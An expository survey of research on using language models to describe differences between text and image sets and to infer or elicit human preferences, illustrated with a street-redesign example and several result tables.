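*Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) used two language models to describe how two sets of texts differ. The proposer, GPT-3, read examples from each set and wrote candidate descriptions. It could read only about five texts from each set at a time, too few to tell a real pattern from a coincidence, so a verifier then tested each candidate on many more examples.

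The researchers first defined what makes a candidate good. Let s be a candidate such as "is about sports", x₁ a text from the first set and x₀ a text from the second. The function hₛ(x₁, x₀) equals 1 if people consider x₁ more s than x₀, and 0 otherwise. The candidate's score is the average over random pairs:

CA(s) = E[hₛ(x₁, x₀)]

To generate candidate descriptions, the researchers showed GPT-3 the examples and had it finish a sentence comparing one group with the other. They ended its output at the first comma or full stop and blocked the word "group". Without these rules, it would typically write that one group was more positive while the other was ungrammatical. That makes two claims, and the second is about a whole group, whereas the verifier can only check individual texts.

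The two sets may overlap, so an atypical example could mislead the proposer. To reduce this risk, the researchers trained a classifier to tell the sets apart and took some of the examples from the texts it classified most confidently. Repeating the process with different examples gave 60 candidates.

Asking people to check all of these would be expensive, so the verifier stands in for them. It reads one text from each set and answers whether the first is more s than the second. It then answers again with the texts swapped, and the method combines the two answers:

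ĥₛ(x₁, x₀) = ½ (V(s, x₁, x₀) − V(s, x₀, x₁) + 1)

V is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". If the verifier answers "yes" and then "no" after the swap, the result is 1. If it gives the same answer both times, the result is ½, so a verifier that always answers "yes" gives no candidate an advantage. The system scores each candidate by averaging the result over 400 random pairs, then outputs the five with the highest scores.

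Neither model had learned to do this, so the researchers also made training data. They collected 302 descriptions, had GPT-3 write texts to fit each one, and paid people to throw out the texts that didn't fit. They then fine-tuned (further trained) both models on the rest.

They tested the system on 54 pairs of sets that people had already described. They rated its sentences against those descriptions without knowing which version of the system had produced each sentence. The table counts only the best of each version's five sentences. Model sizes are in parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network.

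| Version | Same meaning | Close | Correlated but different | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer with 13 billion parameters, no verifier | 4 | 0 | 6 | 44 |
| Same proposer, with verifier | 11 | 6 | 10 | 27 |
| Fine-tuned proposer, with verifier | 22 | 11 | 10 | 11 |
| Fine-tuned proposer with 175 billion parameters, with verifier | 31 | 10 | 7 | 6 |

The share of sentences with the same or a close meaning rose from 7% to 76%. Adding the verifier without changing the proposer raised the number from 4 to 17. This suggests that the untrained proposer had often written a good sentence among bad ones.

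If a system asks people about only one sentence, that sentence may not be the best of the five. The best version's top-ranked sentence had the same meaning as a human description in 13 of the 54 cases and a close meaning in another 19, together 59%.

The ratings are slightly unfair to the system because the human descriptions weren't always right. For example, researchers had often used one collection to test whether models can tell subjective sentences from objective ones. The system described the collection's two halves as film reviews and plot summaries, which is what its creators had put in them. Both descriptions still count as unrelated to the human ones, and they are two of the six in the bottom row.

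A bigger worry is that the system may describe something that is only correlated with the real difference. For a set of messages about people who need shelter, it wrote "is about earthquake". This is a small error when sorting messages, but it changes the question when finding out what people want, because someone's view of earthquakes reveals little about how much they would give up to house the homeless.

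Current models, unlike GPT-3, can read hundreds of short texts at once, so the original reason for the verifier has weakened. Testing each sentence on every outcome is still worthwhile because it gives a count that others can check. For anything the simulation already measures, such as journey time, ordinary code would be more reliable than either model. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their verifier was worse than a simple rule at checking whether a message contained a link.

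### Giving the system a goal

A sentence can perfectly separate two sets of outcomes and still be useless. For example, "The street has been redesigned" is true of every outcome of the redesign and of no outcome of the rival plan, but residents learn nothing new from it.

Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, dealt with this by telling the proposer what the comparison was for, such as learning how the side effects of two drugs differ. They also changed the score. For each text x, T(h, x) is the certainty, from 0 to 1, that sentence h is true of it. The validity of h is its average certainty in set A minus its average in set B:

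V(h) = E_A[T(h, x)] − E_B[T(h, x)]

(V here is a sentence's score, not the verifier's answer from the earlier formula.) People judge relevance separately. If someone wants to know how high-scoring essays differ from low-scoring ones in writing style, "achieves higher scores" has a validity of 1 but is irrelevant.

The researchers tested the effect of stating the goal on 300 artificial problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In one, the goal was to find the difference in topic between a set of English texts, mostly about sports, and a set of French texts, mostly about art. Every text was in its set's language, but in some problems as few as 60% had their set's topic, so a system that ignored the goal would tend to report the language. Stating the goal made the system correct 12% more often. On real collections, such as airline reviews and doctors' notes, it made the candidates relevant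 31% more often.

A city could use the same approach by asking how two plans differ for people who walk. This would probably remove "the street has been redesigned" from the list of differences, but it could also omit any mention of increased noise at night, which bothers people in bed. Whoever writes the goal therefore influences which differences residents hear about.

The researchers warn that their system finds correlations, not causes. First-class passengers may write different reviews because they differ from other passengers, not because of the seats. But if the simulations of two plans start from the same conditions and differ only in the plan, a reliable difference between the two sets of outcomes is an effect of the plan, at least according to the world model.

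### Comparing sets of images

*Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (Dunlap, Zhang et al., 2023) adapts the proposer and verifier to images, which would suit a city with many renderings of each plan. Its system, VisDiff, captions 20 images from each set, and GPT-4 proposes differences based on the captions. VisDiff then uses CLIP, a model that turns images and sentences into comparable embeddings, to measure how well each proposed difference fits every image in both sets. It ranks the differences by how well they separate the sets.

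The researchers tested VisDiff on 187 pairs of image sets. One of the 50 hardest pairs contrasted people practising yoga in the mountains with people meditating there. On these 50, VisDiff scored 61% for its first sentence and 80% for the best of its first five, with half marks for partial matches.

They also tried a more direct method. They averaged the embeddings of each set, subtracted one average from the other and had a language model put the result into words. This method's first sentence scored only 12% on the hardest pairs. It scored 68% on sets that mostly differed in style, such as ordinary photographs and sketches. The researchers think subtraction works when one set has a quality that the other lacks. "Clip art of a dog" minus "a dog" leaves "clip art", but "cat" minus "dog" leaves nothing that has a name. Most choices between plans are probably more like the cat and the dog,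 since each plan has things that the other doesn't.

### What a high score leaves out

Suppose a system simulates 100 outcomes of the redesign and 100 of the signals-only plan. The sentence "most buses run on time" is true of 70 of the redesign outcomes and 20 of the signals-only outcomes, so its validity is 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50. The table shows this invented example and three others.

| Sentence | True under the redesign | True under the signals-only plan | Score |
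|---|---|---|---|
| Most buses run on time | 70 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.5 |
| The corner café closes | 70 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.5 |
| Drivers cut through the side streets | 100 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.5 |
| A cyclist dies in the first ten years | 3 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0.03 |

The pairwise score from 2022 would rank these sentences in the same order. If we draw one outcome of each plan at random, the buses run on time only under the redesign in 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of draws and only under the other plan in 0.3 × 0.2 = 6%. The remaining 38% are ties, which count as half, so the score is 0.56 + 0.19 = 0.75. This equals (1 + 0.5)/2, where 0.5 is the difference in probability, 0.7 − 0.2. The same conversion works for any sentence that is either true or false of each outcome.

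The first two sentences have the same scores, but a resident could easily welcome one and dread the other. The scores also don't show how often punctual buses and a closed café occur together. Under the redesign, they could coincide in anywhere from 40 to 70 outcomes.

The third sentence also scores 0.5, even though it describes a choice between a certainty and a 50% chance. Residents should therefore see both frequencies, not just the score.

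The sentence ranked last is probably the one people would most want to hear. The 2023 system would drop it, because it discards any difference that isn't statistically significant at a strict threshold (0.001), and 3 cases in 100 against none doesn't meet that threshold. With 400 simulations of each plan and the same rates, the sentence would pass, but it would still come last, because the score measures how much more often something happens, not how bad it is.

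The difference between two real image sets can also have several good descriptions. Dunlap and colleagues compared pictures of dining tables from two versions of a well-known image collection, and both "birthday party" and "people posing for a picture" were valid descriptions. VisDiff ranks the second higher because it separates the sets better, but a person choosing between the sets may care more about the first.

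Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised this problem in response to the 2022 system. He liked the work but thought "summarizing differences between distributions" was too strong a claim. In his view, the system finds a hypothesis that is good for predicting which set an example came from, but it might not capture all or even most of the differences.

He also hoped for a tool to measure how much of a trained classifier's performance people could reproduce using only a sentence. Suppose a classifier that sees everything about an outcome can tell which plan produced it 95% of the time, and a person who knows only whether the buses run on time can do so 75% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the sentence about buses accounts for 25 of the classifier's 45 percentage points above chance, or 56%.

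A low figure would be a useful sign that something is missing, but a high one wouldn't show that the description is complete. "The street has been redesigned" identifies the plan every time, even though it leaves out the details. Tests for omitted facts therefore need a standard other than how well a sentence separates the outcomes.

This matters when a person's answer depends on which difference the sentence mentions. Many residents will say yes if they hear only that the buses will be more punctual, and many of the same people will say no if they hear only about the café. A system that recorded these as answers about the two plans would conclude that residents contradict themselves, even though they have consistently said that they like punctual buses and want to keep the café.

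It would be safer to record each answer as a judgement about the sentence, and to ask about the plans only after showing several sentences with their frequencies. Zhong and colleagues suggested in 2022 that future systems might combine sentences, because one short sentence often can't capture a difference with many aspects. A system could look for a second sentence among the outcomes that the first fails to separate, such as the 70 and the 20 in which the buses run on time. This would cover more of the difference, but the cyclist's death would still be far down the list unless the system ordered it by something other than frequency.

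## Working out which differences matter to a person

Comparing two street plans could produce thousands of differences, but a resident might have the patience for only a few dozen questions. A system could narrow the list using what people already do, before asking them anything. If residents regularly walk a longer way home to stay under the trees, the system has some reason to ask about trees.

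### Changes in behaviour that the instruction doesn't explain

*Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* applies this idea to teaching robots. Suppose a person wants a robot to "throw away the can" and steers it through the task in two rooms. In one room a shirt lies on the floor, and the person drives the robot straight across it to the bin. In the other there is a drill on the floor, and the person goes around it. The instruction mentions neither object. The method looks for the reason in four steps:

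1. Detect an unexplained change. Call the two starting scenes s and s′ and the instruction ℓ. The variable Δ(s, s′, ℓ) is 1 if the person behaves differently in the two scenes in a way that the instruction doesn't account for, and 0 otherwise. In the simulations, a program set it to 1 when two recorded motions were far enough apart even though the instruction alone gave the same simplified picture of both scenes.
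2. Ask a language model for explanations. The prompt lists what the scenes have in common and what each has that the other lacks, and adds that the user took different paths. The model replies with several possible preferences, such as "avoid electronics", and gives each a probability.
3. Choose one, or ask the person. If one candidate clearly leads, the system adopts it. If the probabilities are spread out, it asks the person to state the preference in words.
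4. Simplify the state. The language model judges which types and colours of object matter, given the instruction and the preference. The program blanks out everything else, and the robot learns from what is left. For someone who avoids electronics, the drill stays in the picture and the shirt disappears.

The third step measures how spread out the probabilities are by calculating their entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. Three candidates with invented probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5% have an entropy of about 0.6. Four candidates at 30%, 30%, 20% and 20% have an entropy of about 1.4. The researchers set the threshold at 1, so the system would act on its best guess in the first case and ask in the second.

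Comparing two scenes makes the language model's task much easier. A room may hold fifty objects, and a person could have a preference about any combination of them, but only a few of those preferences would explain why the person swerved in one room and not the other.

To test the version that never asks, the researchers simulated nine scenarios in which a robot arm picked up, placed or swept things. The method learned each scenario from 20 demonstrations, half with the relevant feature (such as a hot stove to sweep around) and half without it. It tended to succeed more often than methods that learned from raw images or from images simplified using the instruction alone, but the advantage was statistically significant in only four scenarios. Each test used just five scenes.

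They then invited 12 people to state more personal preferences, such as a favourite food. Participants found that describing a preference in a sentence was significantly less frustrating and took less effort than correcting a list of relevant features. City residents would probably also rather write "I want to cross without running" than tick boxes in a list of two hundred features. Robots that learned from the participants' sentences also succeeded more often than those whose training involved no questions.

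After demonstrations with the drill and the shirt, a real four-legged robot avoided a laptop and walked across a pair of trousers. The person may have wanted it to avoid electronics, or to avoid hard objects that it could trip over. Both explanations fit all four cases equally well, because the drill and laptop are hard while the shirt and trousers are soft. A wooden block on the floor would have told the two apart. The robot behaves sensibly either way, but a system that then asked how much the person would give up to protect their electronics could be asking about the wrong thing.

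### Finding the feature that the model lacks

This method registers that behaviour changed but makes no use of how it changed. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, compared the motions themselves. Their system, ALGAE, uses inverse reinforcement learning, which means working out from someone's behaviour what they are trying to achieve. It scores a motion τ by a weighted sum of its features φ(τ), such as its distance from the goal, with weights θ. It assumes that people favour motions with higher scores:

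p(τ | θ) ∝ exp(θ · φ(τ))

If only two motions were possible, this would be the Bradley–Terry formula. ALGAE then repeats a loop:

1. Fit the weights to the person's demonstrations, starting with distance to the goal as the only feature.
2. Compute the best motion according to those weights.
3. Compare it with what the person did, and stop if the two are close enough.
4. Otherwise, show a language model both motions, labelled as correct and incorrect, and ask for one new feature that explains the difference.
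5. Have the language model write code to measure that feature, add it to the list and start again.

Suppose a person guides a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee around a laptop. The first model's only feature is distance to the goal, so it sends the cup straight over the laptop. The language model compares the two paths and proposes distance to the laptop as the missing feature. The first model is then refitted with this feature, and its path also goes around the laptop.

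In simple grid worlds, ALGAE scored 0.99 or 1.00 on a scale from 0 for the worst possible motion to 1 for the best. The table shows its scores for the simulated arm when the researchers changed the goal after training. In the third column, a language model proposed features from a description of the task without comparing any motions. In the fourth, the model also chose the weights.

| What the person cared about | ALGAE | Features from the description | Features and weights from the description | Random motion |
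|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the cup away from the laptop | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Keeping the cup close to the table | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Keeping the cup upright | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| Keeping the cup away from a person | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.38 |

Comparing motions helped a lot with the laptop but made no difference with the person, perhaps because a robot obviously shouldn't spill coffee on people. When the language model had only a description to work from, it also tended to list many irrelevant features. ALGAE's advantage was larger on a real robot that fetched a watering can, watered a plant and carried a wet rag past a textbook, because a cluttered room has more irrelevant features to list.

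A city could use the same loop on residents' answers to questions. Suppose a model with weights for journey time, parking and trees predicts that residents will split evenly over a plan, but 80% of them reject it. A language model could compare that plan with one whose result was predicted correctly, and might suggest that the rejected plan puts a bus stop under people's bedroom windows.

Peng and colleagues decided when to stop the loop by checking the motions against the true list of features, which nobody has in practice. The method can also only use reasons that the language model is likely to generate, so it will work worst for people whose reasons are unusual.

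A loop that only adds features can also end up with a long list of narrow ones. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) reports that ALGAE scored perfectly on a small navigation task when the only fault was a missing feature, but scored 0.59 when an existing feature was too specific. The paper's own system, FLEX, starts from a spoken correction such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" It can add a feature for distance to the laptop, widen that feature to cover all electronics, and remove a feature that no longer seems relevant. Widening is risky too, because the person may care only about the laptop. Similarly, a resident who objects to losing the oak outside her door may or may not mind losing the other eleven trees.

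### Evidence in the state of the world

People also leave traces of their preferences in the places they use. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, inferred preferences from a single snapshot of a room. In their example, Alice sends her robot to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase in the way. The vase is still intact even though Alice has been walking around the room for some time. If she didn't care about it, she would probably have broken it by now.

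The strength of this evidence depends on how much people have used the room. Suppose a careless person would have a 10% chance of breaking the vase each day and a careful one 0.5%. After 30 days, the vase would survive 4% of the time with the careless person and 86% of the time with the careful one. If both kinds of person seemed equally likely at first, an intact vase makes it about 95% likely that Alice is careful. After two days, it would be only 55%. (These figures are invented.)

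The researchers' algorithm does this for every possible history of the room. Let s₀ be the snapshot and θ the weights that describe what Alice wants. Then

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(history | θ),

where the sum covers all the histories that end in s₀. The algorithm looks for the weights that make the snapshot most probable.

This requires strong assumptions. The robot has to know how the world works to tell what Alice caused from what would have happened anyway. Somebody has to write the list of features by hand, and the value of a state has to be a weighted sum of those features. Alice has to act roughly rationally, meaning she nearly always picks an action that is much better than the others and chooses almost at random between similar ones. The robot also needs an estimate of how long she has been acting.

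Under these assumptions, the algorithm worked in several small grid worlds. The robot avoided the vase, and when it saw a basket of apples near some trees, it harvested more. In another world, Alice had used up a battery to keep a toy train running, and the robot correctly concluded that it could use the other battery. Penalties for side effects, including relative reachability, did not lead the robot to harvest apples, and they discouraged it from using the battery because they also penalize changes that people want.

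The algorithm failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. She had no reason to go near it, so the robot could infer nothing about her preferences from the vase's survival, and broke it. When the robot didn't know where Alice had started, it considered more routes, including some that passed the vase, and left it intact.

Overestimating how long Alice had been acting strengthened the evidence that she cared about the vase, but it also made her seem to have little interest in apples, because two apples in 100 steps is few.

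Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019) explain in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, a plainer account of the work, that the evidence about preferences comes from people's effort. Keeping a vase intact takes some care, but a vase gets dusty whatever its owner wants, so dust is weak evidence of the owner's preferences. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats the observed state of the world as something people have in effect chosen. Its example is a spotless carpet, which suggests that people have been walking around it.

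This partly answers Armstrong's worry that a list will omit things people never think about because those things have always been there. A snapshot can reveal background conditions that people maintain, such as pruned trees, but not those that persist without human effort. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which everyone wants and nobody has had to arrange. Quiet nights on a street may be another example.

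The original algorithm is practical only in tiny worlds because it has to go through every possible past. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) trained models to simulate a person's actions backwards from the present, and used them to reproduce a skill in a physics simulator from a single state. The simulator is much more complex than a grid, but still far simpler than a real street.

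Preferences inferred from a snapshot also favour the status quo. If Alice's room is a mess, the inference gives the robot no reason to tidy it, even if she has just asked it to. The researchers added the inferred preferences to the requested ones, but they would prefer the robot to notice the conflict and ask Alice what she wants. In a system that asks people about differences, a snapshot may be most useful for finding such conflicts.

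### Comments on what a robot did

People watching a robot often suggest changes without being asked, such as "move farther from the stove". Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, built a system that learns from such remarks. They first collected pairs of motions, each with a sentence about how the second differs from the first, such as "move faster". At this stage the sentence only describes a difference, whether or not anyone wants the robot to move faster.

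From these pairs, the researchers trained models to embed motions and sentences in the same space. Let φ_A and φ_B be the embeddings of the two motions and ψ the embedding of the sentence. Training raises the value of

1 / (1 + e^(−ψ · (φ_B − φ_A))),

which is high when the sentence's embedding points in the same direction as the change from A to B. Subtracting embeddings worked badly for describing most pairs of image sets, but here the training makes the result of the subtraction match a sentence. On new motions and sentences, the directions agreed in 84.9% of cases in one simulated environment and 82.9% in another.

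A person then watches one motion at a time and comments on it. The system adds the comment's embedding to the motion's embedding to represent an imaginary improved motion. It then fits a Bradley–Terry model in which the person prefers this improved motion to the real one and to the improved motions that other comments would have produced. Someone who mentions the stove could have mentioned the speed instead, so the stove probably matters more to them. An ordinary choice between two motions doesn't give this information.

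That last inference needs some care because, in the researchers' simulations, the chance that a person mentions a feature depends on its weight multiplied by how far the motion falls short of the ideal on that feature. If a robot is slow but already far from the stove, people will comment on its speed, even if they care more about its distance from the stove. Similarly, residents may complain about scarce parking and say nothing about the trees because nobody has cut them down yet.

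Ten people tried the system with a real robot arm that had to pick up a spoon without passing over a pan. On average, they scored it 23.9% higher than a system that learned from choices between two motions, and they took 11.3% less time per question, even though they had to type their comments. But eight found choosing convenient, and six found commenting convenient. Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, extended the system to pick the motion whose comment should be most informative, which raised scores by 8.31% over showing motions at random.

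Both versions learned from sentences about features the researchers had listed beforehand, such as speed and distance to the pan. They can identify which of these features a person cares about, but they can't be relied on to interpret a comment about an object missing from the training data.

Some comments are also too short to interpret on their own. "Stay away" could refer to the table, the laptop or the person sitting there. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) resolved such instructions by giving a language model the person's demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points. If the demonstration bends away from the laptop and the shortest path doesn't, the instruction probably means "stay away from the laptop". The correct reading was among the model's answers 76.4% of the time.

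A language model then marks which parts of the state are relevant to the clarified instruction. The training randomly changes the other parts and penalises the preference model if its scores change. This is safer than deleting those parts, because the language model makes mistakes. If the demonstrations show that a part marked irrelevant does matter, the preference model can still use it. With this training, the preference model needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than one that used the instruction only as an extra input.

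| Instruction | Share of marked parts that were relevant | Share of relevant parts that were marked |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 53% | 91% |
| Clarified by the language model | 71% | 88% |
| Clear from the start | 79% | 100% |

Clarifying the instructions removed many irrelevant items but also a few relevant ones. This is a good tradeoff for a robot with few demonstrations to learn from. It is less attractive for elicitation, because leaving out a relevant question can keep the person from learning that the trees would be lost, while an irrelevant question only wastes a minute.

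### When behaviour has another cause

These methods mostly model people as noisily rational, meaning they are more likely to choose options that are better for them and their mistakes are random. But people also act out of habit or because they have no alternative, and they overlook things systematically.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, studied the case in which people fail to show a preference that they do have. Someone who is busy keeping a cup upright may pass a laptop at varying distances, although they would hate to spill coffee on it. The researchers gave each feature i its own level of attention βᵢ, alongside the weight θᵢ that reflects how much the person cares:

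P(τ) ∝ exp(Σᵢ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ))

The demonstrations depend only on the product βᵢθᵢ. If the product is zero, the person may not care about the feature or may not have been paying attention to it, and more demonstrations of the same kind will not show which.

Their method therefore looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, since people tend to keep a feature steady when they pay attention to it. It judges this variation by comparing it with simulations in which a robot either pursues the feature or ignores it. A language model helps filter out features that nobody would care about. The robot then says what it is uncertain about, such as how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations with that in mind. In simulation and with a real robot, this recovered people's preferences significantly better than asking at random. In the user study for *Asking Smarter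 Questions* (2026), participants get a similar explanation before a series of choices between motions.

The opposite mistake is to see a preference where there is none. Suppose a resident cuts through the park by day and takes the main road home after dark. A language model might well infer that she likes well-lit streets. If the probability that she cares about lighting starts at 50%, and after dark people who care take the main road 90% of the time and others 10%, her behaviour raises that probability to 90%. But if the park closes at dusk, everyone has to take the main road after dark, so the probability should stay at 50%.

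*Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* prompts a language model for the preferences that caused a change and requires their probabilities to add up to 1. This leaves no probability for other causes, such as a locked gate that forced a detour. The entropy test wouldn't detect the problem, because the model can be confident about which preference would best explain the detour even when no preference caused it. Adding "a constraint, a habit or a mistake" to the candidates would be an easy improvement.

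A snapshot also may not show whether people prefer what they have or lack an alternative. Old trees may be standing because residents love them or because a preservation order forbids felling them. Forty full parking spaces may belong to people who enjoy driving or to people whose last bus leaves at six. If the system records the second group as wanting parking, it may never ask them about a later bus.

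More data of the same kind won't correct such errors, because the park is locked every night. It would help if that constraint changed. If the park stays open late one summer and the resident still takes the main road, lighting becomes a better explanation, though habit remains possible. Without such a change, somebody has to ask her why she takes the main road.

For these reasons, behaviour is a better guide to what a system should add to its list than to what it should leave out. Residents' routines can show that they value shade or a quick route to the shops, but reveal little about events that have never happened on the street. If no cyclist has died there, no one's behaviour shows how they would weigh a death against a faster journey, so a system that kept only differences supported by past behaviour would drop a cyclist's death from its list first.

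## Asking questions and fitting a preference model

To learn how residents would weigh a change they have never experienced, a system has to ask them. It can ask in several ways, and each kind of answer gives a preference model different information.

| Form of question | Example | What the answer provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A choice between two outcomes | "Would you rather have today's street or the redesign?" | A verdict on all the differences together | It doesn't show which difference decided the matter |
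| An open question | "What do you want from this street?" | Concerns that nobody had listed | It is hard to turn into weights |
| An invented edge case | "Would you give up every tree for a one-minute journey?" | The point at which a preference gives way | Nobody may ever propose such a plan |
| A request for reasons | "Which of these changes decided your answer?" | The features that deserve the credit | People may leave some reasons out |

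A choice between two outcomes fits directly into the Bradley–Terry formula, but it carries at most one bit of information. Researchers have tried to make each choice more useful or to collect richer feedback alongside it.

### Questions written by a language model

Li and colleagues ran an early test of open questions and edge cases. They gave 388 people five minutes each to convey their preferences on one of three subjects: which online articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and what a valid email address looks like. In their method, GATE, GPT-4 asked some participants open questions, asked others yes-or-no questions, and had others judge cases it had made up, such as stealing the bread from a large company that would barely notice. Other participants wrote a paragraph describing their preferences. GPT-4 then used each person's answers or paragraph to predict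 their judgements of new cases.

GATE's questions led to better predictions than the paragraphs in 6 of 10 comparisons, and in 7 of 10 when the score also rewarded speed. The yes-or-no questions did better than the paragraphs on all three subjects, although the moral study was too small to rule out chance.

The paragraphs failed partly because people didn't know what they had left out. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or .co.uk, but later accepted one ending in .edu. People who had written about their taste in articles rated how well they had covered it at 5.3 out of 7 on average, but only 3.9 after seeing the test cases.

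GATE has no way to calculate what is still unknown about a person's preferences. It only prompts GPT-4 to ask the most informative question it can.

### Choosing the most informative comparison

Handa and colleagues replaced that instruction with a calculation. In their system, OPEN, GPT-4 lists ten features of news articles, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by likely importance. The system also keeps a large collection of guesses about the person's weights. Each question compares two options that have two features each, which allows 990 different questions. For each question q, the system calculates the expected information gain:

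EIG(q) = H(θ) − E[H(θ | answer to q)]

Here θ stands for the person's weights and H for entropy, the measure of uncertainty that the robot in the drill example used to decide when to ask. The formula subtracts the uncertainty that will remain, on average, after the answer from the current uncertainty about the weights. GPT-4 puts the chosen question into words and makes up an article to illustrate each option. Once the person answers, the system favours the guesses that fit the answer.

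The same quantity is easier to calculate as the uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if we knew the weights. Suppose half the residents care mainly about trees and the other half mainly about parking. The system asks a new resident to choose between saving six trees and saving fifteen parking spaces. Residents who care mainly about trees choose the trees 90% of the time, and those who care mainly about parking choose them 10% of the time. The two answers are therefore equally likely, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If we knew which kind of resident she was, 0.47 bits would remain, so the expected gain is 0.53 bits.

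Now suppose the system asks whether the lamp posts should be green or grey, and half of each kind of resident would choose green. The answer is just as hard to predict, but it reveals nothing about trees or parking, so the gain is zero.

Earlier methods for language models generally picked the question whose answer was most uncertain, and would have rated these two questions equally. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, compared the two approaches by asking each of 200 simulated users five multiple-choice questions about films. Picking questions by the full formula led to better recommendations than letting the language model choose its own, but picking those with the most uncertain answers brought no improvement.

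They also found that language models are bad at keeping track of information from earlier in a conversation. In a game of twenty questions about animals, GPT-4o found the right animal 93% of the time when the system removed every candidate that contradicted an earlier answer, and 25% of the time without this filter.

Handa and colleagues tested OPEN on people, with about 40 in each condition. Participants answered questions for five minutes and then chose between two real articles 15 times. OPEN's weighted sum predicted these choices better than GPT-4 did from the same questions and answers, and OPEN's questions were more useful than comparisons that GPT-4 generated. Participants also conveyed their preferences significantly less accurately when they had to read the comparisons as raw lists of features.

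When GPT-4 made the predictions, it did far better with answers to open questions than with answers to comparisons. But OPEN couldn't use free-form answers to set its weights, and its combination of comparisons and a weighted sum still did best overall.

*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to score each remark on every preference dimension. Those scores update the same collection of guesses about the person's preferences that the comparisons do. The system can also ask which of two dimensions matters more, and it can record rules such as "keep the disabled parking bay". Without that rule, enough minutes saved could outweigh the loss of the bay in a weighted sum.

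In tests on choosing an investment portfolio, GUIDE recommended much better portfolios than OPEN after a single question. Its average regret, meaning how far the recommendation fell short of the best available portfolio, was 0.278, compared with OPEN's 0.678. After five questions it was 0.038. (GUIDE also ran on a stronger language model, so the comparison isn't entirely fair.)

A version of GUIDE that only asked for choices between portfolios started at 0.279, so the variety of questions doesn't explain the head start. Both versions had an initial estimate based on a survey of real investors, and both looked for relevant dimensions before refining the weights. For at least two of the five kinds of investor, the choice-only version ended with lower regret, because the full system's later questions sometimes made good estimates worse.

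All the investors were simulated, and each had a hidden weighted sum of the kind GUIDE is meant to recover, which real investors may not have. Li and colleagues had also tried replacing their participants with GPT-4. The simulation predicted reasonably well which methods worked for articles and email addresses, but not for moral judgements. Some questions about a street would be moral ones, such as how many minutes saved are worth a risk to cyclists.

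Another option is to train a language model to imitate the calculation, so it can pick good questions by itself. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) tried this, but the skill did not carry over to tasks the model was not trained on.

### Asking for the reason behind a choice

A system can look for a better comparison, or it can ask why the person chose as they did. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) had people choose between two mushrooms, compare them feature by feature, and describe which features mattered. The method treats any feature a person doesn't mention as irrelevant to that choice.

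This lets the system create extra data. Suppose a resident prefers today's street, with 20 trees and 40 parking spaces, to the redesign, with 8 trees and 25 spaces, and mentions only the trees. If parking played no part in her choice, she would still choose the 20 trees with the parking figures swapped. The system can therefore add a comparison she never made, in which 20 trees and 25 spaces beat 8 trees and 40 spaces. With six features and only one mentioned, a single answer yields up to 31 extra comparisons.

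The method needed fewer answers than one that learned from choices alone, and the advantage was greatest when few features mattered. It also worked with real, messy remarks about flights, which GPT-4 converted into lists of relevant features. In a study with 36 people, describing the important features did not significantly increase time taken or frustration. With only 12 people per group, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate increase.

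The participants in that study judged how tasty each mushroom was using a formula the researchers had trained them on, not their own tastes, so they knew exactly which features counted. A resident may leave out parking because she doesn't care about it, or because she chose based on the trees before considering it. In the second case, the extra comparisons could teach the model something false. The researchers limited this risk by swapping only the values that appeared in the original pair, instead of assuming that an unmentioned feature never matters.

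### Finding and naming the dimensions

Wojtowicz and colleagues reversed the roles in *From Weights to Words* (June 2026), where the system suggests reasons for a person's choice and the person corrects those reasons.

The method starts with the difference between two options. If φ(a) and φ(b) are the embeddings of options a and b, the difference vector is

δ = φ(a) − φ(b),

a list of 4,096 numbers. A preference model could give each number its own weight, but a person who answers twenty questions supplies far too little information to determine 4,096 weights. The researchers therefore restrict the model to ten or fifteen directions in this space, each with a name that people can understand. They find them in five stages:

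1. Collect reasons. The system samples 100 pairs of options, some similar and some very different. For each pair, a language model imagines a large and varied group of people and lists five reasons to choose each option. The reasons have to be general, such as a taste for slow-building tension, and can't mention the options by name.
2. Merge them. The language model groups the reasons, about a thousand in all, into some 50 recurring themes.
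3. Name the dimensions. It condenses the themes into a short list of qualities that an option can have more or less of. "Humour" qualifies, but "humour versus horror" doesn't, because a film can have both or neither.
4. Score the options. For each dimension, the language model compares pairs of options and picks the one with more of the quality. It judges every pair twice, in both orders, and the system discards inconsistent verdicts. A Bradley–Terry model turns the remaining verdicts into a score for each option.
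5. Find the directions. A regression finds the direction vₖ in the embedding space that best predicts the scores on dimension k.

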